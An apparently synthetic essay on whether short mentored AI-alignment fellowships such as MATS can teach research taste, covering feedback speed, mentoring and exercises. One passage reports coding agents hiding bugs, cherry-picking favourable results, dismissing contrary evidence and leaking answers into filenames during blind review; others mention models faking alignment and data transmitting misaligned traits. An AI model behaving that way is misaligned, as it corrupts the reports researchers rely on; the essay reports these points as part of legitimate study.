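# Can short mentored fellowships teach research taste in AI alignment?

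## What are these fellowships, and what would it mean for one to teach research taste?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Many people enter the field through a short research fellowship. An organisation pays a newcomer to work on one project for roughly three to six months, under a mentor who already does alignment research. The best-known programme, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), reports that more than 500 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

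Fellows usually learn some technical skill, and most finish with a piece of work. Research taste is harder to define, but researchers use the phrase for the judgement that guides open-ended decisions about which problem to take, which experiment to run, how to read a result and when to stop. Employers value it and programmes hope to develop it. Whether a few months is long enough is an open question. It is difficult to answer from the work fellows produce, because a good paper written under a good mentor is weak evidence of the fellow's own judgement.

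### A fellowship from the fellow's side

Applicants to MATS start with a general application, which includes essays and a short reasoning test. Those who pass this stage in the Empirical track take standardised tests of technical skill and research taste. They then apply to streams, each made up of one or more mentors, a research area and the fellows attached to them. Mentors interview and rank the applicants they like, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make offers.

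*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one successful application for autumn 2026, which took 35 to 40 hours. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview that was mainly about research taste. MATS puts its acceptance rate at about 4 to 7%. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2024) reported a rate of 15% of 429 applicants a few years ago.

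The main programme then runs for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Mentor and fellow settle on a project early, and the fellow normally works on it for forty hours a week. How much say the fellow has in choosing the project varies widely between streams. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, but many get more. Fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort reported a median of two hours of communication a week and an average of three, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The median comes to about twenty hours over a ten-week programme with the mentor whose judgement the fellow might hope to absorb.

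Most fellows also meet every week with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who follows the project's progress and helps when it gets stuck. MATS first tried the role in autumn 2023 with the fellows of Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, and Perez received a weekly written report on each fellow's progress. One argument for the role is that fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from their mentors, because mentors help decide who continues after the main programme.

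About halfway through, fellows traditionally hand in a research plan. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, the plan had to name a risk from AI, give a theory of change (an account of how the research would reduce that risk) and describe a project that fit that theory. At the end, fellows present their results at a symposium to people from the wider field.

After the first three months, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, with funding, continued mentoring and more independence. MATS says that about 75% of fellows go on to the extension, and that it accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. A typical fellow therefore gets more than three months, so we need to specify which phase we mean when we make claims about what MATS teaches.

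Other programmes are organised differently. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four under a single supervisor, and every team must submit a paper. Fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, choose among projects that its researchers pitch. The newest of the four is a pilot that OpenAI (2026) announced in April. Its fellows get mentoring, computing resources and API credits but no access to the company's internal systems.

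| Programme | Length | Mentors | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, ARC and elsewhere | Research plan and symposium presentation |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks (next round: 11 January to 9 April 2027) | One supervisor for each team of 3 or 4, typically from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research or a university | A submitted paper |
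| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Anthropic researchers | A public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months (14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027) | OpenAI researchers | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

The last column matters for taste because a team with thirteen weeks to submit a paper doesn't have time to pick a bad problem and slowly find out that it was bad, which is one way people learn to pick better ones. LASR Labs seems aware of this, and sets aside the first week for participants to read and criticise a handful of possible projects before they say which they prefer. It recommends the programme to people who want better research taste, but also tells applicants that learning to see which projects are promising "often takes many years".

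### Two definitions and two kinds of taste

In a definition MATS published in 2024, utilistrutil and colleagues name three things the programme selects for and develops. Depth is expertise in one specialist area, and breadth is familiarity with the whole field. Taste is good judgement about research direction and strategy. It includes judging which questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, how to weigh risks such as speeding up AI capabilities, and when to drop a line of research or change course.

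Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has mentored around 60 MATS fellows, defines taste more broadly. In *My research process* (2025), he counts as taste all the intuition and judgement a researcher uses to make open-ended decisions with no obvious right answer. Choosing the problem is the most visible case, but taste also includes noticing that an odd result deserves a second look, designing an experiment that cleanly separates two explanations, and seeing which single claim in a set of messy findings is worth communicating. It is partly gut feeling and partly explicit knowledge of how the systems work and what the field has already tried.

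The two definitions overlap more than their headings suggest, since the MATS list also includes testing assumptions and choosing hypotheses. They differ mainly in emphasis, but this affects how much practice in taste a fellowship can be said to give. On Nanda's definition, almost any fellow who runs experiments for three months will get some. If taste mostly means judgement about direction, a fellow who receives a ready-made problem may get very little.

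It helps to divide research taste into two kinds: strategic taste, which concerns the choice of problems and directions, and experimental taste, which concerns the design and interpretation of experiments once the problem is fixed. Nanda draws much the same distinction, calling the second kind "tactical", and bases it on how quickly feedback arrives. Feedback takes minutes to days for a particular experiment, but months or even years for a choice of problem.

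A project by Anthropic fellows contains an example of each. The fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model acquired the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and it persisted despite rigorous filtering of the data.

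The next step, varying the base model, shows experimental taste. The fellows found that the effect occurs only when both models start from the same base model. This counts against the natural first guess that the numbers contain a coded reference to owls, since any capable model trained on them should then pick it up. It suggests instead that the effect depends on something the two models share. The experiment takes few resources, separates the two explanations, and gives an answer fairly soon.

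Before any of this, somebody had to use strategic taste to judge that a curiosity about owls and numbers deserved months of effort. The case for it is that developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so an unwanted trait might spread through data that looks harmless. Whether that was the best use of those months depends on what else the researchers could have done and on whether the effect turns out to matter in practice. Nobody can find that out within a few days. The finished paper has the fellows' names on it regardless of which fellow or mentor made either judgement.

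### Why employers care

MATS sorts researchers into three rough types. Connectors link theories about AI risk to work that people can do on real systems, and so create new research directions. Iterators develop existing directions by running many experiments quickly and learning from each. Amplifiers know enough research to be useful at it, but their main strength is managing people and projects so that a team can grow. The types come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 31 interviews with senior people in the field.

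At that time most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies needed people to clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, while those with ten to thirty had begun to want Amplifiers even more. Few were looking for Connectors. A small organisation usually forms around one founder's idea and has limited use for a second person with a grand idea. One interviewee, asked whether the organisation could do with another "big ideas" person, said the ideas "would have to be really good".

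Employers still cared about taste. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators can develop strong research taste through repeated experiment, and the large companies were most eager to hire experienced ones, who can plan a whole series of experiments without writing up every intermediate result. In 2024, employers didn't want newcomers with strategic ambitions and no track record. Some growing organisations reported that vision and taste seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise.

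For the next survey, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS in the last quarter of 2025. Current demand still favoured Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive, and describes it as the ability to find promising directions, scope projects and set priorities "without constant guidance".

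The field is short of senior people who can supervise others, which explains much of the demand for researchers who can direct themselves. An organisation with money but no spare supervisor turns down many able people who can't yet do this. It gains little from hiring someone whose past research depended on a mentor's good judgement.

The forecast deserves some caution. Teichman presents the findings as a synthesis of impressions, and told a reader who asked how well the 2024 survey had held up that MATS had not specifically checked. People inside MATS also have different expectations. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. But he agreed that organisations are bottlenecked by a shortage of people who can soon become research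 leads, setting a direction and taking responsibility for it.

### Teaching, lending and selecting

If a fellow finishes with an excellent paper, the hopeful interpretation is that the fellowship taught judgement. The fellow would now make better decisions than before, after months of watching a mentor make them, trying it themselves, and hearing what they got wrong.

The fellowship may instead have lent the fellow the mentor's judgement. In that case, the mentor knew which problem was worth working on, noticed in week four that the main experiment had a flaw, and said in week eight which result to build the paper around. The fellow did the work well but left with about as much taste as on the first day. Nanda tells beginners that relying heavily on mentors and established directions is normal, and that trying to force good taste too early can backfire. Lending judgement may even be best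 for the research itself, since a good problem gets solved.

The programme may instead have selected people who already had taste. MATS has been fairly open about this. yams and colleagues wrote that these skills usually take years to develop, while the research phase lasted ten weeks, so the programme depends heavily on identifying talent. They added that MATS finds it more reliable to admit applicants who are already 90% of the way there than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Kidd says that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average. A programme that admits perhaps one applicant in twenty, and tests some applicants for research taste, would produce researchers with good taste even if it didn't teach it.

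These readings can all look the same while the fellowship lasts. They come apart at the next project, when the mentor is gone.

If the fellowship taught judgement, the former fellow should choose and run that project better than they could have before the fellowship, and better than a similar applicant who just missed a place. A fellow might get much better at designing experiments but no better at choosing what to work on. In that case, the fellowship taught experimental taste but supplied strategic taste only while it lasted.

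If a fellowship only lent fellows their mentor's judgement, their next project should be weaker. The code would still be good and the write-up clear, but the question would be duller, or would be the mentor's old question with a small change. Employers worry about this, and some of the people Teichman interviewed said that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

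If the fellowship selected people who already had research taste, a fellow's next project should be good, and a near-miss applicant's next project should be about as good. A strong record after the fellowship is evidence that fellows didn't only borrow their mentors' taste, but both teaching and selection predict such a record. Only a comparison with similar people who did not attend can separate the two.

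In practice, fellows may have their mentors around for a long time. MATS fellows keep their mentors during the extension phase, though at a greater distance. More than a third of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time, where their former mentors may well be colleagues. A fellow who does twelve weeks and then a full year's extension might not choose a problem alone until fifteen months after starting, and will have learned some things by then simply from experience.

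## Why is choosing a problem learned more slowly than running an experiment?

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network. A newcomer starts with poor intuitions and improves them by seeing many decisions and how each turned out. The longer outcomes take, the fewer examples they see, and the outcome of choosing a problem takes longest. Nanda thinks talent matters too, but by this argument even a very talented fellow would develop strategic taste slowly, because a few months provide so few examples.

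Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher whom Nanda credits for some of these ideas, made the same point earlier in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Olah suggests collecting much more feedback that is worse but easier to get, for example by asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas. Researchers can also get feedback from other people's work, because someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and others will eventually publish some of the rest.

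In a 2025 guide for newcomers to interpretability, Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly feedback arrives:

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting its result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to drop a direction; spotting a bad idea without doing the project first |
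| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

The line between experimental and strategic taste is less clear than the table suggests. Nanda notes that parts of some skills in the top row are slow to learn. A fellow can misread a ten-minute experiment for weeks, because learning to see that a result doesn't support a claim takes much longer than learning to read a graph. Deciding whether to drop a line of work is partly a strategic judgement, but a fellow can make several such decisions in a three-month fellowship.

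Nanda advises beginners to learn the fast skills first and "cheat" on the slow ones by taking a problem from a mentor or extending a published paper. This is sensible if the aim is to become productive quickly, but it delays practice in choosing problems.

### Counting decisions in twelve weeks

Suppose a fellow makes three decisions about experiments each week for twelve weeks. By the end, they have seen about 36 outcomes, but they have chosen only one project, and nobody knows yet how good that choice was. At one project every twelve weeks, they would need more than eight years to finish 36 projects, and even then they might not know whether the work mattered.

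A fellow learns somewhat less from the 36 outcomes than from 36 unrelated ones, because they all come from one project and many teach similar lessons. The fellow makes only one project choice, but can also learn from watching the rest of the cohort make theirs. However, those projects end at about the same time, and their value is just as uncertain.

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, one fellow's account of attending MATS from January to March 2026, describes a similar rhythm. Every Thursday, the fellow and a teammate presented the week's experiments to their mentors in a session of just under an hour. The fellow often learned in these sessions that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. The fellow also repeated some mistakes in setting up experiments, each time sure that it wouldn't happen again, and mildly regretted not having kept a log. So even a quick outcome may teach little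 unless the fellow stops to work out what went wrong. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour on this after every small project, even one that lasted only a few days.

### When experience produces good intuition

In some kinds of work, people's judgement doesn't improve however many examples they see, contrary to what the comparison with a neural network assumes. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when it does improve. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

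Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available when someone makes a decision have a stable relationship to what happens afterwards. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

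Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers later identified the cues by interviewing them, and used those cues to train new nurses. Long-term political forecasting is the opposite case. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because large historical events are too complex to forecast far ahead. If they are right, more practice wouldn't have helped the experts.

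A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Good poker players lose hands that they played correctly, but they still get better because good bets pay off more often than bad ones over many hands. Researchers may likewise be able to learn to choose projects well, even though many well-chosen projects fail. But they have far fewer chances to learn, since a poker player sees more hands in an evening than most researchers see projects in a career.

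Kahneman and Klein also describe what they call fractionated expertise, where a professional has skill at some tasks but none at others that look closely related. They think this is the normal case. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Most of Kahneman's examples are people who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term ones.

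The feedback argument predicts something similar for a fellow. After three months, they might have developed real experimental taste while their strategic taste is still unreliable, and their success with experiments could make them trust both. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Nanda has noticed that new researchers usually become convinced a direction is important well before they can tell good directions from bad ones.

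### Does alignment research give good enough feedback?

Experiments on existing models often give quick feedback. A fellow can rerun a test with one change and see by the afternoon whether the result holds. The feedback is less clear when a result has several explanations, but the fellow can usually design another experiment to tell them apart.

Choosing a problem involves at least two predictions. The first is that the project will produce a clear result, which a fellow can check during the fellowship or soon after. The second is that the result will help make AI safer. Much alignment research is about systems that don't exist yet, so a proper test of this prediction may be years away. Even then, if a future system behaves well, it will be hard to tell which of several hundred earlier projects helped.

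Interpretability shows how long the second kind of feedback can take even for experts. Part of the field long hoped to fully reverse-engineer the internal computations of AI models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind interpretability team had turned away from this goal over the previous year, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Nanda's guide for newcomers also lists several fads, each popular for a year or so before researchers ran into its limits. They include the study of tiny models trained on artificial tasks, which Nanda had worked on, and small refinements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret.

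If a fellow had joined the field at the height of one of these fads, their mentor would probably have liked a project that followed it, the experiments would have produced results, and a conference might have accepted the paper. The fellow would have learned from this quick, encouraging feedback to choose more projects of the same kind.

Kahneman and Klein, borrowing a term from Robin Hogarth, call an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lesson from its feedback. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. A research fad can also confirm itself, because people who share a taste review the papers and advise the newcomers.

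A mentor's opinion is an imperfect substitute for the real outcome. In a reply that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticism of respected mentors. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and were wrong.

Nanda's team tries to get better feedback by attaching each project to a proxy task, a test that researchers can run today and should track progress towards a longer-term aim. For example, they might test whether an interpretability method can find the hidden goal in a model trained to have one. The method either finds the goal or it doesn't, so a fellow can learn within weeks whether the project is making progress. Someone still has to judge whether success on the test will carry over to more capable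 systems, and feedback on that judgement is slow.

The gap between today's models and the systems that worry alignment researchers has also narrowed. Nanda points out that models can now detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, or pretend to be aligned. Researchers who once had to guess whether such behaviour would appear can now study it directly. In such projects, they can already test at least part of the second prediction.

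Alignment meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions reasonably well for running experiments, and partly for predicting whether a project will work. Too few outcomes have come in to know whether the environment is regular enough for people to learn to predict which projects will matter in the long run.

### What fellows can learn without waiting

The feedback argument is strongest for intuition. Nanda also counts explicit knowledge of the field as part of taste, and thinks it is much easier to learn. A fellow can get much of this knowledge from reading and conversation, without waiting for their own project to succeed or fail.

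Some of this knowledge never appears in a paper. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow describes having two good ideas and learning only by chatting with other fellows over dinner that people were already working on them. The fellow believes that outside MATS they would have pursued both dead ends. Those conversations immediately improved the fellow's choice of problem, but may not have improved the fellow's instinct for which ideas are good.

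How much a fellowship can improve strategic taste therefore depends on how much of that taste is knowledge and how much is trained instinct. A few months among well-informed people could help a lot if experienced researchers choose problems well mainly because they know the field. But if they choose well because they have watched many projects succeed or fail, a fellow will need more time to gain that experience. Nanda gives both a role but doesn't say how large each one is.

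### When the first ideas fail

Early interviews with seven current or former MATS mentors about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts suggest that some fellows didn't make much use of the few outcomes they got. Mentors said that many fellows got discouraged when they couldn't quickly find a promising direction, or when the first one or two they explored didn't work out. The most promising fellows stayed curious and energetic even without a clear direction. They were also better at getting unstuck, by reading around the problem or asking other researchers for help.

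One or two failed directions are very weak evidence of whether someone can choose problems, because we should expect about that many from a beginner, and probably from an expert too. But if each takes three weeks, two use up half of a twelve-week fellowship, and the fellow still needs something to present at the end.

Nanda describes the opposite problem. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to a flawed idea and don't engage well with criticism, and seeing a few exciting ideas fail tends to help a lot. A fellow who gives up after two failures and one who won't give up at all both learn less from their failures than they could.

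The 2022 interviews are old, and they give the impressions of seven people without counting how many fellows became discouraged. By the following winter, MATS had already added research strategy workshops and more staff support. Still, the mentors' complaint is a reason to consider more than how many outcomes a fellow sees, because the fellow also has to be willing to try another idea after a bad one.

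### What coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, have begun to reduce the engineering skill that AI research requires, as Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution discusses. In September 2025 Nanda wrote that one group of MATS fellows had been strikingly better than the group six months earlier, and attributed a good part of the difference to better language models. Nanda still advised learners against relying on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, except for first drafts and throwaway work. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* reports that its author was using Claude Code for all their coding a few months later.

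That fellow also learned to run experiments in parallel, using 32 graphics processors for half an hour instead of 2 for 8 hours overnight. The total computing time is the same, but the fellow sees the result before lunch and can act on it that afternoon. MATS paid for this from a budget of $1,000 per fellow per week, which it planned to double for the next cohort.

Suppose the fellow in the earlier illustration completes nine experiments a week instead of three. If they stay on one project for all twelve weeks, they see 108 outcomes, which is a lot of practice for experimental taste, but they still choose only one problem. They could instead split the fellowship into four three-week projects and choose a problem four times. Each project would get 27 experiments, not far short of the 36 they ran in the whole fellowship at the slower pace. By the end, they could probably say which of the four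 projects had produced a clear result.

Nanda recommends something like this to people learning on their own. They should work in sprints of one or two weeks and switch projects after each sprint unless the current project is going very well. Some fellowships already leave room for this. In early 2026 Team Shard, a MATS stream led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, spent about five of its twelve weeks on small experiments to find a project worth doing. The fellow thought most other teams spent no more than two.

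The fellow's attention may now limit how many experiments they can run at once. The same fellow tried four serious ones, each with its own agent, but couldn't keep track of them properly, so all four had critical logical flaws. The fellow then settled on two experiments, with extra agents for small jobs such as making graphs.

The agents also made some results harder to trust. They hid bugs, picked out favourable results and dismissed contrary evidence as noise. When the fellow asked for a blind review of a dataset, the agent often put the answer in the name of the file it gave the reviewer. The fellow warned that these details would soon be out of date, and newer agents may do better. But Kahneman and Klein call for feedback that is clear as well as fast, and when an agent reports a broken experiment as a success, the fellow gets feedback sooner but learns something false from it.

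Experienced people are better able to catch this. In the interviews that MATS Research published, people at AI companies said that senior engineers notice and correct bad design in an agent's code, while junior engineers often accept it. The same is probably true of experiments. If so, fellows with the least experimental taste will get the most misleading results from their agents, unless a mentor checks the work closely.

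AI agents speed up experiments much more than they shorten the wait to learn whether a problem mattered. New models now come out every few months, so a fellow who studies a quirk of one model can soon check whether its successor has it too. But a fellow whose project is meant to help control much more capable systems has to wait for those systems to find out whether it mattered, however quickly they finished the experiments.

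## How does a mentor pass on judgement in a few months?

A mentor has watched many projects succeed or fail, and a new fellow would need years to see as many. The case for apprenticeship is that mentors can write down only part of what they learned from those projects, so fellows can't learn all of it by reading.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but can't fully explain. Most of us can recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but we couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi argued that science depends on such skills, and that an apprentice has to learn them from the example of someone who has them.

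### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to learn such a skill from one another. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

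Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Secrecy explains some of this. One of the laser's developers told Collins that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work. But even people who wanted to help didn't know which details mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which researchers at the time thought insignificant, so even a visitor who examined the machine closely could have failed to ask about it.

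The study is somewhat encouraging for short fellowships, because only four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced involved a long stay at another laboratory. Visits and phone calls were often enough. However, the visitors were physicists who already knew a lot about lasers, and they could tell whether they had learned the skill by whether their laser worked. They were also learning to build something that someone else had already shown was worth building. The study is therefore better evidence about experimental taste than about strategic taste.

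Collins also thought it was hard to say when someone had learned a piece of tacit knowledge. A pupil can sensibly say that Mr Jones taught them to solve equations in the third week of January, but it would be odd to say he taught them to use symbols that week, because people pick that up gradually from many examples. Decades later, in a 2021 *Q&A* with Physics Today, Collins said that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate facts. If research taste is like that, twelve weeks of immersion could help a fellow a good deal without making them fluent.

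### Making thinking visible

A fellow can't watch a mentor lose interest in an idea the way a tailor's apprentice can watch the master cut cloth. Allan Collins, Brown and Newman tried to solve this problem for schools in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986). Allan Collins was an education researcher, not the sociologist named Collins who studied lasers.

The three started from Jean Lave's description of a tailoring shop in West Africa, where apprentices learned in stages. First the master models the task while the apprentice watches. Then the apprentice tries it while the master coaches, giving reminders and doing the parts that are still too hard. As the apprentice improves, the master gradually withdraws this help. Watching comes first because it gives apprentices a picture of the whole task, which they use to understand the master's corrections and later to correct themselves.

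To teach thinking this way, the expert has to think aloud. So does the learner, because otherwise the expert sees a wrong answer but not the step that led to it. Collins and colleagues suggest that expert and learner take turns at the same kind of problem and compare their approaches. They developed the method for reading, writing and mathematics, so using it to teach research is an extrapolation.

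A mentor could follow these stages with experiments. In week two, the mentor might look at a puzzling graph and say aloud what they would check first. By week five, the fellow would suggest a check first and the mentor would correct them. By week ten, the fellow would decide what to check and tell the mentor afterwards. New results arrive every few days, so the mentor can withdraw help gradually.

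Choosing a problem is much harder to teach this way. It usually happens once, at the start, when the fellow knows least and the mentor has most reason to step in. By the time the mentor could safely leave the choice to the fellow, there is no second problem to choose. The extension phase at MATS, when fellows work more independently, partly makes up for this.

Teaching also conflicts with getting the project done. In traditional apprenticeship, the job determines what the apprentice practises, which Collins and colleagues considered one of its great inefficiencies. In a fellowship, the paper usually determines this. A fellow who most needs practice in designing experiments may spend three weeks cleaning data because that is the next step for the paper. Mentors have their own work too. In the winter 2023-24 cohort at MATS, 95% of mentors said that another fellow would leave them less time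 for their own projects.

### Predicting the mentor's answer

Nanda calls mentors perhaps the biggest accelerator of research taste, and recommends a routine for learning from them. Before asking a question, the fellow predicts the mentor's answer and the reason for it. If the prediction is wrong, the fellow finds out what the mentor knew or noticed that the fellow didn't. The fellow then paraphrases the mentor's reasoning and asks what is missing. Nanda says this last step is one of the most effective ways they have found to learn from people.

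Suppose a fellow wants to detect when a language model is lying. They have trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and it gives the right answer 95% of the time. All the lies in the data came from prompts that told the model to lie. The fellow is choosing between two experiments:

- **Experiment A** repeats the test on three other models.
- **Experiment B** keeps the same model but adds prompts that mention lying and then ask for an honest answer.

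Before the meeting, the fellow writes down that the mentor will choose A. They are 70% sure, because a result that holds in four models is more convincing than a result in one.

The mentor chooses B. The probe might be detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. If so, it could score 95% on all four models and still be useless. The fellow already knew how they had made the dataset, but hadn't asked what else differed between the honest answers and the lies.

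The fellow then paraphrases this: "So A would only show that other models contain whatever the probe is picking up." The mentor agrees, but adds that B takes one afternoon and that there's no point in running A if the probe fails B. The fellow had missed this second reason and would not have learned it by just nodding.

Before running B, the fellow also predicts that the probe will mistake fewer than 10% of the new honest answers for lies. It mistakes 60% of them, so the mentor's worry was justified. But B would have been the better choice even if the probe had passed, because only B could distinguish between the two explanations.

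The fellow has received two kinds of feedback on their experimental taste. Within minutes they learned from the mentor's answer how a more experienced person would choose, and the same day they learned from the result how the probe behaves, which the mentor hadn't known either. To find out whether they have learned the general lesson, they need to predict the mentor's choice again on a problem unrelated to lying.

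A fellow can use the same routine for strategic taste by predicting which of several project ideas the mentor will like best. Here they get the first kind of feedback but may wait years for the second.

### Watching a mentor work

Published papers leave out most of the dead ends, so a fellow who only reads papers sees few of the decisions that led to the result. Some mentors therefore do research in front of their fellows. For the winter 2023-24 cohort, Nanda ran a remote training phase before the main programme. The first three weeks included live research sessions, brainstorming about open problems, paper discussions and a lot of pair programming. Pairs of participants then spent two weeks on their own small research projects.

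Fellows watch first and practise afterwards, much as in the tailoring shop. Live research can show them both kinds of taste, since the mentor may decide how to test an idea and then whether to keep working on it. But watching alone gives fellows no feedback on their own judgement. They get some if they try to guess each decision before the mentor makes it.

Itamar Pres, who took part in an earlier round, said the live research, the paper critiques and the feedback on his intuitions made him both more confident and more sceptical, a combination he noted is unusual. This is one person's impression, but it is roughly the change we hope to see in someone whose taste is improving.

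### Exercises for research taste

Olah suggests that a mentor rate each idea on a fellow's list of research ideas from 1 to 10. The fellow thinks about the scores, then discusses any remaining disagreements with the mentor. A mentor can rate ten ideas in one meeting. The exercise trains strategic taste, but the feedback is only the mentor's opinion.

*Research Taste Exercises* also recommends interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored. Both could improve a fellow's strategic taste by giving them reasons to consider, but the fellow wouldn't learn from either whether their own choices are good. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the researchers whose suggestions Olah collected, writes a short proposal before spending more than a month on a project, explaining why the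 question is interesting and what he expects to find. Colleagues can criticise the proposal straight away, and he can check the expected findings when the results come in.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, built a course of exercises. The table shows five of them.

| Exercise | What the fellow does | Where the feedback comes from | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
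| Runtime estimates | Estimates how long each part of a program will take to run | Running the program | Experimental taste: judging what an experiment will cost |
| Ball and cup | Works out where a ball will land after rolling off a ramp, and places a cup there | Dropping the ball | Experimental taste: finding the hidden assumptions in a prediction |
| Fast experiment design | Thinks of quick ways to look at a system that might reveal something unexpected | Wentworth's opinion | Experimental taste: choosing informative experiments |
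| Alignment game tree | Lists proposals for aligning AI while partners look for flaws, then tries to fix them | The partners' objections | Strategic taste: spotting problems that defeat many proposals |
| Plan feedback | Presents a research plan to the group | Wentworth's opinion | Strategic taste: choosing a direction |

Only the first two exercises have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and neither closely resembles choosing a research problem. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth (2022) acknowledged that fast experiment design relied heavily on his own feedback and still needed work. Participants told him that doing the exercises even once was valuable, but he had no idea whether the exercises taught lasting skills.

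*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* gives a participant's view of the course in late 2022. The course ran for six weeks, with four sessions a week, usually about an hour each. The participant found several exercises very good for producing ideas, but couldn't get far with those that involved running and interpreting experiments on a small neural network. They enjoyed the session on research plans, but thought most of its value came from hearing what Wentworth found interesting, which they could also have learned from his posts.

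Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had needed more time and attention than he gave them. He also thought he had got one exercise wrong, in which participants were supposed to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture. It had gone well with people he had selected differently, but many in this group produced a definition and never claimed anything about it. Even someone who has run an exercise before may find it hard to know how much help a group of learners needs.

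### How much can fit into twenty hours?

The median MATS fellow spends about 20 hours with their mentor. If half of that time goes to progress updates and practical problems, and each decision takes ten minutes to predict and discuss, the fellow could practise on 60 decisions. That is a useful amount of practice for experimental taste. If they spent one of those hours on a list of project ideas, they could also get several opinions on strategy.

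Not every fellow gets hours like these. One wrote in the final survey that their mentor worked remotely and that, towards the end, they met once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly for the fellow to report progress. Another fellow's mentor wanted them to write code without thinking about the bigger picture. A third did talk through different lines of thought with their mentor, and called this "a huge value add".

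A fourth said that their mentor consistently gave good advice about research directions, and that they would have done far less valuable research alone. This is high praise for the mentor, but a fellow who had only relied on the mentor's judgement, without learning it, could say the same.

Fellows gave their mentors an average rating of 8.1 out of 10, and 38% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the rest chose their peers. Fellows can practise with each other as often as they like, for instance by predicting the results of each other's experiments. A peer is less likely than a mentor to know the right answer, but Collins and colleagues point out that apprentices who see others at different stages learn that skill comes gradually, and can judge their own progress better.

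Research managers help mentors use their hours well. After the 2023 trial, Perez said the notes from the manager's weekly meetings with his fellows provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. If the mentor has read the update beforehand, the fellow can spend the meeting on decisions.

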